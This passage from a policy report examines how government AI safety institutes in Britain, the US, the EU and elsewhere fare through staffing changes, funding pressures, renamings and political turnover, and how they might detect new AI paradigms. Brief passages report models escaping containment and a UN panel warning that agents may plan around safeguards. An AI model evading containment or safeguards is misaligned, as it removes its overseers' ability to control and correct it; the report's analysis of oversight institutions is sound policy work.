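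The effect may be smaller at an institute, because evaluators have weeks and can ask colleagues, while chess players have minutes and must work alone. It would also depend on the system. Evaluators would soon stop trying to question the planner, because it can't answer. The low-compute learner is more likely to mislead them, since it looks like an LLM and replies to the usual prompts.

A government shouldn't necessarily replace its specialists with newcomers, who might judge a system that talks as they would judge a person. A team that includes people who have worked on robots, games or biological models is probably safer, because they don't share the habits of language model specialists. AISI has made a start. Its Model Transparency team studies whether evaluations remain reliable, and the team's job advertisement lists "changes in model architectures" among the reasons they might not. But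 AISI requires LLM experience for both kinds of post on that team, and would do well to reserve one post for somebody without that experience.

### Pay, contracts and departures

An institute can lose its most transferable knowledge if the person who has it resigns. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team* gives a range of £65,000 to £145,000 for most technical offers. Much of this is a technical allowance on top of ordinary civil service pay, and the allowance is £68,525 at the highest level. Between June and November 2026, AISI raised the base salary at every level but cut the allowance by the same amount, so the total pay bands did not change. Strategy and delivery advisers, whose skills depend least on LLMs, earn £44,620 to £52,090.

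Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the technical staff AISI's "most critical asset" and note that it has attracted talented people despite paying less than the private sector. The US centre also faces limits on pay. In December 2025 it offered $120,579 to $195,200 for an AI research scientist (NIST, 2025). The higher figure was the legal ceiling for most federal salaries that year. The centre hires under a special authority for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates", and a shift to a newly invented method would make that shortage worse.

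Good pay might not be enough to keep people in a fast-changing field. Deming and Noray found that Americans with high aptitude scores were more likely than others to work in science and technology at 24, but no more likely by 40. They attribute this to fast learners gaining more in fields where knowledge accumulates than in fields where it keeps going out of date. An institute could move experienced evaluators into advising or management, so that they would still be available if the technology changed.

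Some jobs are temporary by design. The AI Security Institute's *Research Assistant, Human Influence* listing was for a six-month post, and EU rules limit most contract staff at the Commission to six years. Politics can end an appointment much sooner. The White House removed Collin Burns as head of the US centre after four days.

Neither AISI nor the US centre appears to publish how many technical staff leave each year. If a fifth left each year, about half of today's staff would remain after three years (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). If AI architecture changed gradually, an institute with that turnover could change its mix of skills by hiring different replacements. Turnover would not help if the change were sudden. In a small institute, one resignation might also remove the only person who knew a subject. Transformer reported in July 2026 that AISI had more than three times as many staff as the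 US centre.

Security clearance makes some staff much slower to replace than others. AISI's biological models scientist must pass Developed Vetting, which usually requires about ten years' residence in Britain. The Model Transparency posts need only a basic check before appointment and may be open to applicants of any nationality. So biological expertise, which would best survive a change of architecture, is also among the hardest to replace. A foreign inventor of a new method could join AISI fairly quickly for open research, but perhaps not for work on weapons.

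Departing staff also take knowledge that nobody has written down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded from published papers alone, and those that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who had already built one. An evaluator's unwritten knowledge might include which engineer at a developer gives frank answers, how much a model usually improves after a second week of effort, and why she distrusted some results that looked fine. Her successor could read the logs of every test she ran in AISI's Inspect software, but they wouldn't explain her suspicions.

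## Whether the institutes survive changes of government

An institute's tests, contacts and trained staff are useful in a change of AI architecture only if the institute still exists. Politicians can take away its name, its mandate (the tasks ministers have given it), its budget and staff, or its independence (its freedom to choose what it tests and to publish what it finds), and it can lose any of these without losing the others. For example, an institute could change its name and go on running the same tests, or it could keep its name and staff while ministers stop it from publishing any results.

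An institute's name is the feature that matters least if AI architecture changes. To test the video-trained planner, an institute would need a mandate that covers robots, money for a laboratory and people who can run it. The test would be useful only if people outside the institute learned the result.

### Britain

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded AISI, and Labour inherited it after the July 2024 general election. In August the new government shelved £1.3 billion of Conservative plans for technology spending, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, but kept the institute.

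On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He said it would not work on freedom of speech or on what counts as bias. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and kept its work on weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million international fund for research on alignment, a central topic in traditional AI safety.

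AISI's funding has been fairly steady. The original taskforce started with £100 million, and AISI has since put its funding at £66 million a year. The 2025 Spending Review set departments' day-to-day budgets until March 2029, so the Treasury does not have to reconsider the institute's funding every year. But a minister can still move money within the department, and the next general election is due by August 2029, soon after those budgets end.

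AISI is part of a ministry and has no statute of its own, so a minister could close or merge it without Parliament's approval. In November 2024 Kyle said planned legislation would turn it into an arm's-length body and make developers' voluntary commitments binding, but the government has not introduced such a bill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI would also need legislation to compel companies to share their models.

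Its independence therefore rests mostly on custom. In September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency, as interim director, and AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister, according to Transformer. These ties help AISI's findings reach people who can act on them. They might also make it awkward to publish something that embarrasses the government, though there is no public sign that ministers have stopped AISI from publishing. AISI kept all four things through the 17 days when it had no early access to American models.

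### The American centre's first new name

The American institute had a harder start under its second president. None of its staff attended the Paris AI summit in February 2025, although the US vice president did. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described an early draft of a press release in which the institute kept "safety" in its name and had largely the same responsibilities.

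Five days later, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. He complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security, and said "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*). The institute had never had the power to limit anyone. A week earlier, Lutnick had spoken of it more warmly, as a place where people could ask whether somebody had checked a model, though "we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

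The mandate changed less than the speech suggested. According to NIST (2025), the centre would stay within the agency and serve as industry's main point of contact for testing. It kept its voluntary agreements and its evaluations in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. Its new tasks were to assess foreign systems, look for hidden backdoors in them, and guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. It dropped its earlier emphasis on transparency and reliability.

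The centre's mandate is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and its examples are all dangers that LLMs already pose. This wording could matter if the architecture changed, because an official who wanted to study the low-compute learner while it was still a crude research project would have little risk to demonstrate.

### The centre in 2026

| Date | Event | Mainly affected |
|---|---|---|
| January | Congress allots up to $10 million for the fiscal year | Budget |
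| April | White House removes the director, Collin Burns, after four days; Chris Fall replaces him | Independence |
| May | White House has the centre take down its announcement of three testing agreements | Independence |
| June | Officials tell the centre to stop publishing assessments | Independence |
| July | Fall resigns; the head of NIST becomes acting director | Staff |
| Early autumn | Centre becomes CAISSI | Name |
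| October | White House plans to move three senior officials to its own offices | Independence |

Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with that company. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports that Fall left after three months and that a department official said his appointment had been temporary from the start. Commerce officials expected to name a successor within weeks, but in early November the centre still had only an acting director, Arvind Raman, who also runs the rest of NIST.

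The order to stop publishing came from several officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The halt was meant to last while the government implemented President Trump's June order on model testing. Some officials saw the halt as a bid for control, because they thought the June order had given the centre's existing work to a new group.

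Despite the halt, the centre can apparently still publish general advice and at least some findings about a Chinese competitor. It has issued guidance on incident readiness under its new name, and NIST lists its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, after the halt began. In August, members of Congress began to ask what had happened to the rest of its work.

Secrecy would do more harm after a change of architecture. Universities, non-profits and developers have published many tests of LLMs, so outsiders lose little if one more report is withheld. The centre's report on the planner might be the only one, and if it were secret, other institutes would have to work out the same methods from the beginning.

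The centre's staff still kept testing models. According to Transformer, they seem to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department restricted exports of Mythos and Fable, but the result had little influence on the decision. A handful of advisers and cabinet members with access to the president had the most influence. Transformer also found that the developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed multiple vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI.

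Moving closer to the White House might solve this problem. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Lutnick had invited Kratsios in the spring to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) said that by November staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics told ABC News that political appointees might alter or mute the findings to please the industry. Others thought the centre would gain prominence, and perhaps money.

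The centre could gain influence within this administration, but one of its new superiors was among those who stopped it from publishing. It could also become more closely identified with one president. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up in October, does not look like an alternative home for the centre's work. Its leaders run national intelligence, consumer protection, defence research and federal personnel, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, and none comes from the centre.

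The change from CAISI to CAISSI was trivial compared with all this. It followed from Trump's renaming order, and the centre's published mandate now uses "SI systems" instead of "AI systems". The list of tasks is otherwise nearly the same.

### What ten million dollars buys

The spending agreement for fiscal 2026 gives the centre "up to $10,000,000", as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. Members of the House asked for full funding the next year in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), and noted that NIST, the centre's parent agency, received $1.85 billion, of which $55 million was for AI. The centre's share is at most about half of one per cent of NIST's funding.

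Press comparisons of the centre's budget with that of Britain's AISI differ because they count different funds. ABC News puts the centre's allocation at about an eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer says AISI has almost six times as much as the centre. It adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund to the centre's allocation, for a total of $15 million. At $1.30 to the pound, AISI's £66 million is about $86 million, which is 8.6 times the $10 million allocation and 5.7 times the $15 million total.

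The American centre has lasted, but it could hardly afford to adapt to a new AI architecture. Its $10 million appropriation would pay 51 people for a year at the top salary it offered AI scientists in December 2025, leaving nothing for computers, pensions or travel. Adapting one chemical-weapons evaluation to the planner, at our hypothetical figure of £12 million, would cost more than the entire appropriation.

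### Did "security" save the institutes or hollow them out?

Critics of the renamings can point to real losses. When the British institute stopped working on bias, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was deeply concerned. If employers used the low-compute learner to sort job applications, it might discriminate in ways nobody had seen in LLMs, and AISI would have no mandate to check. In America, the centre's new mandate includes opposing some foreign regulation, which is hard to reconcile with measuring risks impartially.

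Defenders of the change reply that the institute would probably have been closed otherwise. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the 2025 change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name, and credited bipartisan support for it. The institute was an obvious target because it had "safety" in its name and a Democratic founder. The new president had revoked his predecessor's AI order on his first day, and his vice president had told the Paris summit that worrying about safety would not win the future.

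This defence is more convincing for the United States than for Britain, where Labour had kept AISI under its old name for seven months and had shown no wish to close it. The American case is also a guess, because we can't know what would have happened in 2025 had the institutes kept their old names. AISI's alignment fund does show that a security institute can continue doing safety research if its ministers allow it.

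But the defenders should worry that the security mandate also made the publication halt more likely. Officials responsible for cyber weapons have a good claim to control evaluations that concern them, and they are used to keeping such work secret. The security argument may have kept the American centre open, but it also gave Cairncross a reason to take charge of it. The government would have found it harder to classify the work of a civilian body that tested AI for consumer safety, though it could have ignored, and perhaps abolished, such a body more easily.

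### The network, South Korea and France

The institutes' international network also dropped "safety" from its name. Governments founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in late 2025. It continued to produce joint guidance for evaluators under the new name. In May 2026 NIST renamed its AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of outside organisations, the NIST AI Consortium. The consortium's work now includes promoting American AI technology, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026).

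South Korea's institute has a stronger legal position than either AISI or CAISSI and has been through more political upheaval. It opened on 27 November 2024. Six days later President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and by June 2025 Lee Jae-myung, from the main opposition party, had replaced him. During the crisis the National Assembly passed an AI law with an article on an AI safety institute. The law gives the science minister a legal basis for keeping the institute but does not require him to operate one, so a hostile minister could still let it decline.

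France chose a weaker form for its institute, INESIA, which was announced in January 2025 and brings together four existing public bodies without creating a new legal entity. It has avoided the argument about names because the French *sécurité* can mean both safety and security. Because the experts belong to the four bodies, a future government would have almost nothing to abolish, but the bodies could also send the experts back to their old work without anyone announcing that the institute had closed.

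### How long government agencies last

The political scientist Herbert Kaufman reported in 1976 that, of 175 American government organisations that existed in 1923, 148 still existed in 1973. They closed at an average rate of 27.6 per 10,000 a year, about half the failure rate of businesses. At that rate, an agency has a 2.7 per cent chance of closing within ten years.

David Lewis reached a very different result in 2002. He studied the agencies that the federal government created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 62 per cent had been terminated by the end. To compare this with Kaufman's figure, suppose that the government created agencies at an even pace over T years and that each faces the same constant risk h of closing every year. The share still alive at the end is then

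(1 − e^(−hT)) / (hT)

With T = 51, a share of 38 per cent requires h to be about 0.047. That is a 4.7 per cent risk each year, or 37 per cent over ten years, nearly 14 times Kaufman's estimate.

Much of the gap comes from how agencies were counted. Kaufman compared two dates, so an agency created in 1930 and closed in 1950 was left out of his figures. He also looked at organisations that already existed in 1923, many of which had survived their riskiest years. And he treated a body as alive if it kept a continuous identity through changes of name and task, so CAISI would count as alive by his standard.

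Lewis's figures are probably the better guide to a young institute's prospects. He found that political turnover was one of the main causes of termination, because agencies were in more danger once their opponents held power. In later work he found that agencies lasted longer if Congress had insulated them from the president. Neither NIST's centre nor any body within Britain's technology ministry has comparable protection.

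Carpenter and Lewis (2004) found that a new agency's risk of being abolished is low at first, rises for several years and then falls, and that tight public finances increase it. They argue that politicians need time to learn whether a new agency is any good, and stop reconsidering once they have decided. The British and American institutes were three years old in November 2026, so if they follow this pattern, their riskiest years may just be beginning.

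These are averages over agencies that mostly did work such as paying subsidies or managing land. An institute that tests a technology in the news every day might be more or less likely to survive than its age suggests.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had its own experts on new technology, at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It created OTA by statute in 1972, under a board of six senators and six representatives split equally between the parties. OTA wrote about 750 reports, on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. By 1995 it had a budget of about $22 million, nearly $50 million in today's money, and 143 full-time staff.

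Republicans won the House in November 1994 for the first time in 40 years. They had promised to cut spending and wanted to start with Congress's own budget, which funded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Some also thought OTA was slow, or resented its sceptical reports on Ronald Reagan's missile shield. Other Republicans defended it, but it closed on 29 September 1995, less than nine months after the new Congress met.

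OTA had almost everything that people now recommend for AI institutes: a statute, a bipartisan board, a good reputation and a mandate too broad for any change in technology to make obsolete. Congress stopped funding it anyway. Because Congress never repealed the statute, OTA's name and mandate are still in federal law, but it has no employees. CAISI, by contrast, has employees and a small budget, but nobody can count on it keeping its name.

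Some of OTA's work eventually resumed at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which began technology assessments on a trial basis in 2002 and set up a dedicated team in 2019. By then OTA had been closed for 24 years, and few of its original staff were still available.

### If progress stalled before a successor appeared

If LLMs stopped improving in 2027, the next method could take many years to arrive. Expert systems, the leading AI products of the 1980s, failed commercially about 25 years before deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition in 2012.

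There would still be good reasons to fund the institutes. Criminals could keep using existing LLMs, which would become cheaper to run. CAISI also has routine work. For example, it has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, evaluate AI products (NIST). But with few new models to test before release, the access agreements would go unused. OpenAI, which lobbied in 2026 for a stronger centre, might lose interest. A finance minister looking for savings would see that an institute had spent years preparing for something that did not happen.

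At Lewis's average rate, an agency has about a 25 per cent chance of closing within six years. Survival is also too low a standard, because an institute could last through the gap and still end it less prepared for the planner than it was at the start. If AISI lost a fifth of its staff every year, as in the earlier example, and stopped hiring, only about a quarter would remain after six years. Those who remained would probably be the people who check LLM products every day, while management would find it easiest to cut the exploratory work on robots or unfamiliar learning methods.

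Preparation for rare dangers often loses funding this way. After the attacks of 2001, American federal grants to prepare hospitals for emergencies rose to about $515 million a year. By 2020, when Covid-19 arrived, they had fallen to about $275 million, even before adjusting for inflation. Smaller emergencies, including Ebola, had not restored the funding for long.

NASA's budget for finding dangerous asteroids, by contrast, grew from $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014. A meteor that injured more than a thousand people in the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 helped, but the budget had already reached about $20 million the year before. In 2005 Congress had told NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across, so officials could show how many they had found, how many were left and what it would cost to find the rest.

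Such a target is difficult to write for AI because nobody knows how many undiscovered architectures there are. An institute would need to count something more immediate, such as the AI products it had examined for other departments. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's proposal that AISI should support Britain's AI assurance industry would have a similar effect, because private firms would then depend on AISI year after year. All this work would be about LLMs, however. It would keep the institute open and its staff paid, but managers would have to set aside some time for anything else.

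### A statute for the centre, and what it should contain

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill that would put the American centre into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and change the centre's name again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which brings back the initials CAISI. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, proposed $100 million a year but withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to remove a limit on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

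An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year, which it failed to do for OTA. The bill would do more to protect the centre's mandate. Transformer notes that no statute lists the centre's present responsibilities, so officials can reassign them at will, and that codifying them would make it harder for a hostile administration to eliminate the centre. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST.

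The November elections made the outcome less predictable. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that House Republicans still hoped to pass their summer AI bill, which would establish the centre with $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, before the new Congress meets on 3 January. The Democrats who take over will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They would need 290 and 67 to override a presidential veto if every member voted, so anything they pass will need Trump's consent or many Republican votes.

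Many Democrats want stronger AI rules, but not all of them would give the work to CAISI. Josh Gottheimer's bill would have the National Security Agency review models before release (MeriTalk). Ted Lieu's would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Mark Warner wants NIST to lead the testing, while Abdul El-Sayed, a senator-elect, proposes an independent safety agency (Crowell & Moring). Government testing of AI could therefore expand in 2027 while the centre that has done it since 2023 shrinks. In that case, it would matter more whether the centre's staff moved to the agency that took over the testing than what happened to the centre itself.

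Britain has two useful models of its own. By law, ministers cannot use regulations to dissolve the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a funder of risky research, during its first ten years. Parliament could still pass an Act to abolish it or severely cut its funding. Ten years of similar protection for an AI safety institute would cover a fairly long gap between AI methods. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which checks the government's economic forecasts, must by law publish at least two forecasts a year. If AISI or CAISSI had a legal duty to publish its assessments, with a classified annex where necessary, officials could not stop publication without a change in the law.

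Governments could also make developers pay a fee, as American drug companies do for the review of new medicines. This would protect an institute from the annual budget round, but it would depend on the companies it tests for money, and its income would fall if the industry shrank during a stall. Separate funding would also not fully protect an institute from a change of government. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve rather than from yearly appropriations. In 2025 the Trump administration told the bureau's staff to stop work and tried to dismiss most of them, until courts intervened. Congress also cut the maximum the bureau may draw by almost half that year.

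A statute can also make it harder for an institute to adapt to a new architecture. AISI moved from chat models to agents without asking Parliament, because no Act defined its work. If legislators had written "large language models" into its mandate in 2023, it would need an amendment before it could spend money on the planner. A better statute would guarantee the institute's existence, set its funding period and require it to publish, but define its subject as loosely as American law already defines artificial intelligence. The institute could then choose what to test.

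## Whether governments could notice a new paradigm in time

An institute that is free to choose what it tests still has to find out that there is something new to test. A government will respond to a new paradigm only if a signal exists, someone in government sees it, somebody recognises that it matters, and someone with power acts. If each step had an independent 80 per cent chance of success, all four would succeed only 41 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The delays also add up, so an official who reads the decisive paper in its first week gains little if the minister takes two years to respond.

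### What each system would give away

Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, proposed that governments continuously track AI papers, benchmark results, computing power, data and funding. They thought inputs such as computing power and funding could sometimes give earlier warning than test scores. Governments should also track hiring, incidents and information from insiders. The table gives estimates of what each of the four test systems would reveal.

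| Signal | Video-trained planner | Low-compute learner | Continual learner | Composite system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Many early ones, fewer as the work gains value | Perhaps one, little read | Several | Scattered over many fields |
| Hiring | Obvious: many robotics and video engineers | Almost none | Modest | Nothing unusual |
| Investment | Billions | A few million | Looks like money for an LLM | Divided among many firms |
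| Chip purchases | Obvious | Invisible | Look like purchases for an LLM | Look like ordinary use |
| Benchmark jump | Only on robot tests | Yes, if its maker enters one | Scores that rise without a new release | Yes, for the whole system |
| Incidents | Physical accidents | Only after people use it | Odd and hard to repeat | Hard to trace to a cause |
| Insiders | Hundreds | A handful | Dozens | Perhaps nobody who knows the whole |

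An official would almost certainly notice the planner, although she might mistake it for an ordinary robotics project. She would be unlikely to notice the learner unless its maker wanted attention.

Chip and electricity use are the easiest signals to collect. According to Ansari, cloud companies already hold the relevant billing records, and classifiers have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures. But nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers who disguise their work, and no study reports a false-alarm rate for monitoring by power use. The planner's 70 million chip-hours would occupy 30,000 chips for 97 days and draw about 30 megawatts, at roughly one kilowatt per chip including cooling. The learner's 7,000 chip-hours would occupy ten chips for a month and draw about 10 kilowatts, similar to an electric shower.

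### From the transformer to the first taskforce

Google researchers published the transformer paper in June 2017. An official who read it would have learned little more than that the design improved machine translation. By October 2018 she could have seen that it was useful well beyond translation, because Google's BERT, a transformer, had set records on eleven language tasks. In January 2020 OpenAI researchers showed that prediction error fell steadily as models, data and computation grew. GPT-3 followed in May, with 175 billion weights, and could attempt a new task when given a few examples in its instructions. May 2020 was probably the first month when an outsider could have made a strong case for a government taskforce.

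A few people in government noticed the new paradigm early, but most ministers recognised its importance only when their voters were using ChatGPT. In its AI strategy of September 2021, the British government said it took the long-term risk from misaligned general AI seriously, but it set up no institute to study that risk. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the EU Council, added an article on general-purpose AI to the draft AI Act. The article mainly exempted such systems from most duties, and France proposed the opposite the following spring. Britain announced its taskforce in April 2023, 70 months after the transformer paper and 35 months after GPT-3, but only five months after ChatGPT.

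It would be unfair to blame governments for not singling out the transformer in 2018, when several other ideas looked at least as promising. In October 2017 Geoffrey Hinton, a far better-known scientist than the transformer's inventors, proposed capsule networks, which were meant to represent how the parts of an object fit together. A year earlier, DeepMind had published a neural network with its own external memory in *Nature*. A paper on neural networks that work in continuous time won an award at the leading machine learning conference in 2018, whereas the transformer paper had won none there in 2017. The EU had been funding a ten-year project to simulate the human brain since 2013. None of these ideas has had much influence on the leading systems so far. Including the transformer in a list of ten promising ideas would have been a good result for a government office in 2018, and choosing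 it alone would have taken luck.

Counting papers would not have been enough to identify language models as the new paradigm. Whittlestone and Clark cite figures for 2020, the year of GPT-3, when computer vision accounted for 31.7 per cent of AI preprints, and robotics and machine learning had grown fastest since 2015. Their own examples from 2021 are mostly about images and faces. But they also mentioned the scaling results as a sign that future abilities might be predictable, which was a more useful clue than the paper counts.

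### Reasoning models and DeepSeek

A leak from inside OpenAI hinted at its reasoning models ten months before the first was released. In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had warned the board in a letter about a discovery called Q*, although a source told another outlet that the board never received such a letter. In July 2024 Reuters linked Q* to a project on reasoning, and OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 that September. An official could have asked the company about Q* after the first report, but the report was easy to ignore among the many rumours about OpenAI that week, when the board had just dismissed and reinstated the chief executive.

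The British and American institutes published tests of the full model within three months of the preview. Lawmakers took longer to respond, and the EU still hasn't changed its compute threshold.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was visible for longer. Its V2 model started a price war in China in May 2024, and that December it reported in its V3 paper that the final training run cost about $5.6 million. Most officials took notice only after the company released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025 and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app on 30 January, and Australia banned it from government devices a few days later. The US centre published a technical evaluation at the end of September, more than eight months after R1 appeared. The centre found DeepSeek's models less capable than American ones and easier to hijack.

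Officials in 2025 mostly treated DeepSeek as a Chinese company that collected personal data. For noticing a new paradigm, it mattered more that DeepSeek had come close to the leading developers with fewer chips. The institutes had shortened governments' delay from years to months, but only for systems that still answered questions in plain language. In o1's case, the developer had also agreed to let them test it.

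### The EU's qualified alerts

The EU has the most formal warning system. On 1 June 2026 the European Commission appointed 60 independent experts to a scientific panel (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 90*).

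The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. Members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but a simple majority of the panel, 31 of its 60 members, must approve it. Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model or require changes. The Commission may also designate the model afterwards.

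An alert must include the provider's contact details (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). This works for a model on sale, but not for a promising idea in a paper or a composite system that contains no general-purpose model. The panel's power to hold thematic hearings may be more useful in these cases. Three members can ask the chair to arrange a hearing, and the Commission must publish the conclusions. A yearly hearing on learning methods outside LLMs would cost little, but the panel would have to connect it to one of its legal tasks.

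Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts from its panel of scientific advisers from August 2025 until the Commission's full powers began in August 2026. But it didn't appoint the panel's members until ten months into that period, so for most of it there was nobody to raise an alert.

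The panel has since concentrated on the incidents of 2026. The European Commission convened a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, monitoring and recursive self-improvement. The AI Office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had escaped containment, and the panel contributed questions to these requests, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The panel's first work areas are evaluations, weapons, cyber risk, manipulation and loss of control. They do not include new paradigms, although the AI Office has invited members to propose further topics. The panel does not appear to have issued an alert so far.

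The AI Office has shown that it can act quickly. It sent its first formal information requests on 29 August 2026, 27 days after it gained the power to do so, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

Officials tend to respond faster to incidents than to papers. The UN Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, published a brief on the Hugging Face breach two months after OpenAI acknowledged its part in it. In the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel warns that today's safeguards may fail once agents can understand them and plan around them. The panel recognised the incident's importance, but an incident is a late signal of a new paradigm because by then the system already exists and has done some damage.

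### Who watches research outside language models

No government office appears to be explicitly tasked with monitoring AI research outside LLMs. AISI comes fairly close to monitoring AI in general. In December 2025 it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of how AI abilities are changing, having previously shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies (AISI, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*). The models in the report were primarily LLMs (techUK, *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, 2025). Such a report can show that known systems are improving faster than expected, but it can't include a new kind of system until somebody has tested it.

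Other agencies know about unusual research because they pay for it. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and DARPA, the American agency that inspired it, both fund work on new kinds of computing, and their programme managers probably hear of surprising results before any safety institute does. But their job is to make such research succeed, and nobody has told them to warn AISI or CAISI.

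In September 2011, the US intelligence research agency IARPA started a programme to automate the search for new fields, called Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE), according to ODNI's *IARPA Launches New Program to Enable the Rapid Discovery* (2011). Contractors including BAE Systems, Raytheon and Columbia University were to scan 30 years of literature in several languages, according to GovLoop's *Intel Community Operative Builds Electronic Crystal Ball*. The software was supposed to flag both known and novel fields for analysts to examine, with evidence and arguments for each choice.

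By 2020 IARPA's *Anticipatory Intelligence* page listed FUSE under past research. One related paper, *An indicator of technical emergence*, presents a software script that scores how strongly a topic is emerging and describes the results as promising. Such indicators generally look for terms that are new, last for several years, spread among research groups and are used more and more. The word "transformer" could hardly have passed such a test before 2019. Detection in 2019 would still have come four years before the first taskforce, but much too late for the fast scenarios Steven Byrnes has in mind. There seems to be no public evaluation of how many of FUSE's nominations were right, or of whether it detected deep learning, whose breakthrough came during the programme's second year.

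A later American pilot used scientific publications and expert surveys to assess critical technologies. Its report, NNCTA's *Securing America's Future*, still listed insufficient awareness of technology abroad as a problem. It also found that China had the highest share of papers that lead to new fields, so an office that read only English would miss much of this work.

Whittlestone and Clark suggest that governments find better ways of testing robots, which would be particularly useful for noticing the planner. Amazon ran a yearly competition from 2015 to 2017 in which robots picked items from shelves and put them away. Whittlestone and Clark believe the company stopped because progress was slower than it had hoped. If a government had kept such a competition running every year, a sudden jump in the results would be obvious, as long as the planner's maker took part.

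### What insiders may report

Insiders can report work that leaves no trace outside the company, and Barnett recommends protecting them. California's SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers, mainly those who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, and large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for reports. EU whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. A federal whistleblower bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025 does not appear to have become law.

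These rules cover danger and wrongdoing. Suppose one of the learner's engineers wants to tell a government that her firm has found a method that learns a thousand times faster than anything published. She has no breach to report and perhaps no specific danger. Her employer isn't a frontier developer under Californian law, and it could sue her for revealing a trade secret. A government could set up a confidential channel for reporting important technical developments and protect the people who use it as it protects those who report wrongdoing. It would have to keep the reports strictly secret, because a rival could learn a great deal from them.

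### Secrecy, small firms and automated research

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Silence would be less revealing in AI, because leading companies already publish little about their best methods. Hiring is harder to hide. Barnett argues that few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret programme without anyone noticing. A company that needed to recruit 200 people for the planner should have the same difficulty, but one that reassigned ten of its own staff would not.

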